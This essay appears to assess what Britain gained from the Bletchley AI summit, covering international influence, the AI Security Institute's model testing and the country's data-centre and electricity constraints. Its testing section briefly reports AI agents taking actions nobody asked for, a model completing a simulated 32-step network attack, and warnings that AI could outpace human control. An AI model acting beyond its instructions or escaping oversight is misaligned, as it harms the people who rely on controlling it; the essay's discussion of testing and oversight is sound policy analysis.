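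Clark's 2014 and 2023 pieces are hard to reconcile unless he was thinking about different periods. A machine that could replace lawyers would save their employers a lot of money, but in 2023 he argued that AI saved few businesses anything. However, his 2014 prediction was about "the next century", and the 2023 column was about a prime minister who wanted growth soon.

In the older piece, Clark also raised the question of who would receive the money, which he left out of the column. He warned that professionals were in for an uncomfortable time unless they had "a stake in the technology itself". AI could make Britain richer on average while leaving many accountants worse off.

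## Did the summit serve Britain's interests in AI?

The summit helped Britain most with testing AI models. It also gave the country some influence over international discussions, though not the global regulator Sunak had hoped for, and it did little for British AI companies. A government can gain in one of these areas without gaining in the others. Britain has excellent testers but makes none of the leading models, and in September 2026 the White House asked American developers to stop sending theirs to Britain.

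### Influence over international rules

More than three years after Clark reported Sunak's hope of hosting a global AI regulator, no such regulator exists. The organisers seem to have lowered their hopes quickly. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that, in the summer of 2023, they would probably have settled for putting AI safety on the international agenda.

By that standard the summit succeeded, at least for a while. Clifford counted the promise of two more summits as an achievement in itself, because governments would have to come back and account for their progress. South Korea and Britain jointly hosted the next one in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 AI companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. But Britain could not choose the subject of later summits as it had the first, and their hosts had other priorities. France called its meeting in Paris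 in February 2025 the AI Action Summit. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the final statement there, complaining that the text was unclear about global governance and weak on national security. India held an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later.

Ciaran Martin's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, from the Blavatnik School of Government, makes a good case for holding the summit. Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day at Bletchley. He argues that the people who built the internet gave little thought to security, that everyone else still suffers cyberattacks as a result, and that discussing AI early might avoid a repeat. He sees "no obvious downsides" for Britain in other countries accepting its lead, and thinks it something of a coup that they did so only a few years after the Brexit crisis. Britain had no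 rival bidders for the event, and he thinks that without Bletchley no such meeting would have taken place.

Martin also suggested that the summit had prompted the United States to publish its most detailed AI policy just before it began. Like Clark's theory about the trade deal, his suggestion relies on timing and is no better supported.

He also feared that talk of human extinction would divert effort from AI's present risks, just as governments had once worried about a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" while neglecting the flawed software that let criminals steal data on an industrial scale. He doubted that countries such as Nigeria, Brazil and India would fall into line behind what looked like an Anglo-American discussion. India has since hosted a summit with its own agenda.

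Britain is now trying again. Andy Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister in July 2026, told MPs on 30 November that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. In 2027 Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists his four principles for it. People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI must serve the public and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

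These principles are more demanding of companies than the Bletchley Declaration was. Burnham even suggested placing the independent experts inside the companies. But for now he is asking for cooperation, much as Sunak did.

Britain owes its G20 presidency to the group's rotation, not to Bletchley. The summit did leave Burnham with the AI Security Institute, whose expertise he has offered to other countries. In the transcript Byrne (2026) published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham credits Sunak with founding the institute and calls it "a global asset".

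Andrew Orlowski, who had mocked Sunak's ambitions in 2023, was just as critical of Burnham's in spiked's *Andy the NPC is clueless about AI* (2026). He described British leadership on regulation as "the ultimate soft-power exercise" and argued that politicians were panicking about a technology that does not exist. His criticism is less persuasive because the institute's tests did find reasons for concern.

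### The state's ability to test AI models

Sunak had set up the institute's predecessor months before the summit, so Britain might have gained a testing body without Bletchley. The summit added the agreement with developers on testing. Clifford told MPs that governments should be able to test a model in whatever form the public would get it. For example, if a company planned to let customers retrain a model on their own data, testers had to try that too, because somebody might retrain it to do harm. The companies also agreed not to use the testers' questions in future models.

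The institute's most striking results concern hacking. According to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, the institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Its testers have also caught AI agents taking actions nobody asked for, according to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. The institute ran large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, too, and the journal Science published the results.

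The AI Security Institute has also compared private models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. On cyber tasks, two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best private models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. So if testers find that a new private model is dangerously good at hacking, ministers may have only about half a year to prepare before criminals can download a similar one.

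Both of those open-weight models are Chinese, which exposes a weakness in the 2023 agreement. Clifford told MPs that the testing talks excluded China because its AI companies did not serve customers abroad. That is no longer a good reason. The institute can test a Chinese open-weight model once it is public, but by then nobody can withdraw it.

Governments of both parties have continued to fund this work. DSIT, the science department, planned to give the institute £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, which would have been a cut even before inflation. In October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Bloomberg describes the institute as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models.

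The institute also advises ministers directly. On 29 November its directors warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were "highly uncertain" about this (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They also said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The letter was not the only influence on him, as he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend. But without experts of its own, the government would have had to rely much more on what the companies chose to tell it.

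The institute's access to models is less secure than its budget. In September 2026 Anthropic released a model called Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations without letting the institute test it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain until American officials had tested them. "Because they're American companies," an official explained. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported fears in Britain that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier AI.

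The White House relented within weeks. Narayan, the AI minister, had lobbied for the change, and on 12 October he said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. He would not promise that the arrangement would last, saying that a country that depends on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

This episode is the best argument against the summit. Three years after Sunak put off legislation, Britain had skilled testers and a good reputation but no legal right to examine AI models. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's "invaluable work" but identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Developers have no legal duty to give the institute access to their models or to report incidents, and ministers cannot stop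 a release. On this view, Bletchley's success made it easier for governments to put off a law that Britain needed.

A law would have helped only up to a point, though, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer might respond by launching it everywhere else. And if the US government told an American company not to share a model, the company would probably obey it rather than Parliament. Martin's judgement that Britain had little to lose by leading on safety still seems right to me, but he gave too little attention to how much that leadership would depend on American consent.

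### A domestic AI industry

Clark returned to AI in February 2026 with The Spectator's *The glaring flaw in Keir Starmer’s AI plan* (2026), which argues that Britain does not generate enough reliable electricity for the AI industry that Starmer, then prime minister, wanted to build. The online version has no byline, but the leading article in the same issue, The Spectator's *How to fight the AI revolution* (2026), credits Clark with the magazine's argument about AI and energy. It describes that argument as one about "exorbitantly high" prices, although Clark's article is about supply.

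Clark points out that British power stations produce only three-quarters as much electricity as they did in 2000, and that imports met about a seventh of demand in 2024. He treats this as a loss of capacity, but his figures measure output, not how much more Britain could generate. A gas power station that stands idle because French electricity is cheaper that day could still start up if a data centre needed it.

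He also exaggerates the comparison with America. The Stargate project, a plan for huge American data centres, could use up to 50 gigawatts, which he calls nearly twice Britain's average consumption. But his own figure for Britain's electricity use in 2024, 290 terawatt-hours, works out to an average of 33 gigawatts, so Stargate's maximum would be about one and a half times as much.

Britain's plans are much smaller, but still large enough to support his main point. The government wants 6 gigawatts of data centre capacity suitable for AI by 2030. If those data centres ran at full power all year, they would use about 53 terawatt-hours, or 18 per cent of the electricity the country used in 2024. Electric cars and heat pumps will need more power at the same time.

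High electricity prices make the problem worse. British industry pays four times as much for electricity as American industry, according to The Spectator's *Is Keir Starmer prepared for the AI-pocalypse?* (2026), a feature in the same issue. Clifford told the magazine that Britain was still the most expensive country in Europe to run an AI data centre. He thought ministers had made the least progress on energy.

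The government's main answer was its AI Growth Zones, areas designated for data centres. By February 2026 it had announced five, with a promised £36.2 billion of private investment and 18,400 jobs. That is almost £2 million for each job, so the zones would do more for Britain's computing power than for employment. The data centres had been announced but not finished. Britain had 1.8 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2025 and was on course to miss its target for 2030.

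Ministers disagreed about whether AI should get priority on the electricity grid. Ed Miliband, the energy secretary, had a limited number of new connections to allocate and a clean power target to meet by 2030. An unnamed official complained to The Spectator that Miliband did not want to put a data centre ahead of an onshore wind farm. This account comes from one of Miliband's opponents, but the reasoning it attributes to him is sensible enough, because a wind farm adds electricity and a data centre uses it. Clark would reply that a data centre also needs power on days without wind.

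The Spectator made a similar attack in March, in *Does Rachel Reeves know anything about AI?* (2026), about a lecture Reeves gave as chancellor. The writer asks why the number of civil servants in administrative jobs rose by 5,410 in a year if AI is about to make the state more efficient. Like Clark's February article, this one opens by comparing its target with Harold Wilson, jokes about potholes and finds "a big hole" in the government's thinking. Clark may well have written it, but it has no byline, so it can't safely be quoted as his.

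Sunak's summit did not cause any of these problems and could not have solved them. British businesses can also use AI without nearby data centres, since a firm in Leeds can send its questions to a computer in Texas. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, advised Britain to concentrate on using AI well rather than compete in training frontier models. But in 2026 the American government temporarily stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, which showed the risk of relying on foreign suppliers.

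Home-grown companies would reduce that risk, but in February the government's £500 million fund for British AI had not yet invested any money. In July Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) urged the next prime minister to build up the national strengths and alliances that give a middle-sized country leverage. By October the Treasury was promising to "scale up home grown AI firms" in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

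The summit may still help British industry indirectly. The MPs on the business committee think Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems are safe and work as their makers claim. This work would draw on the skills the institute has gathered and use far less electricity than a data centre.
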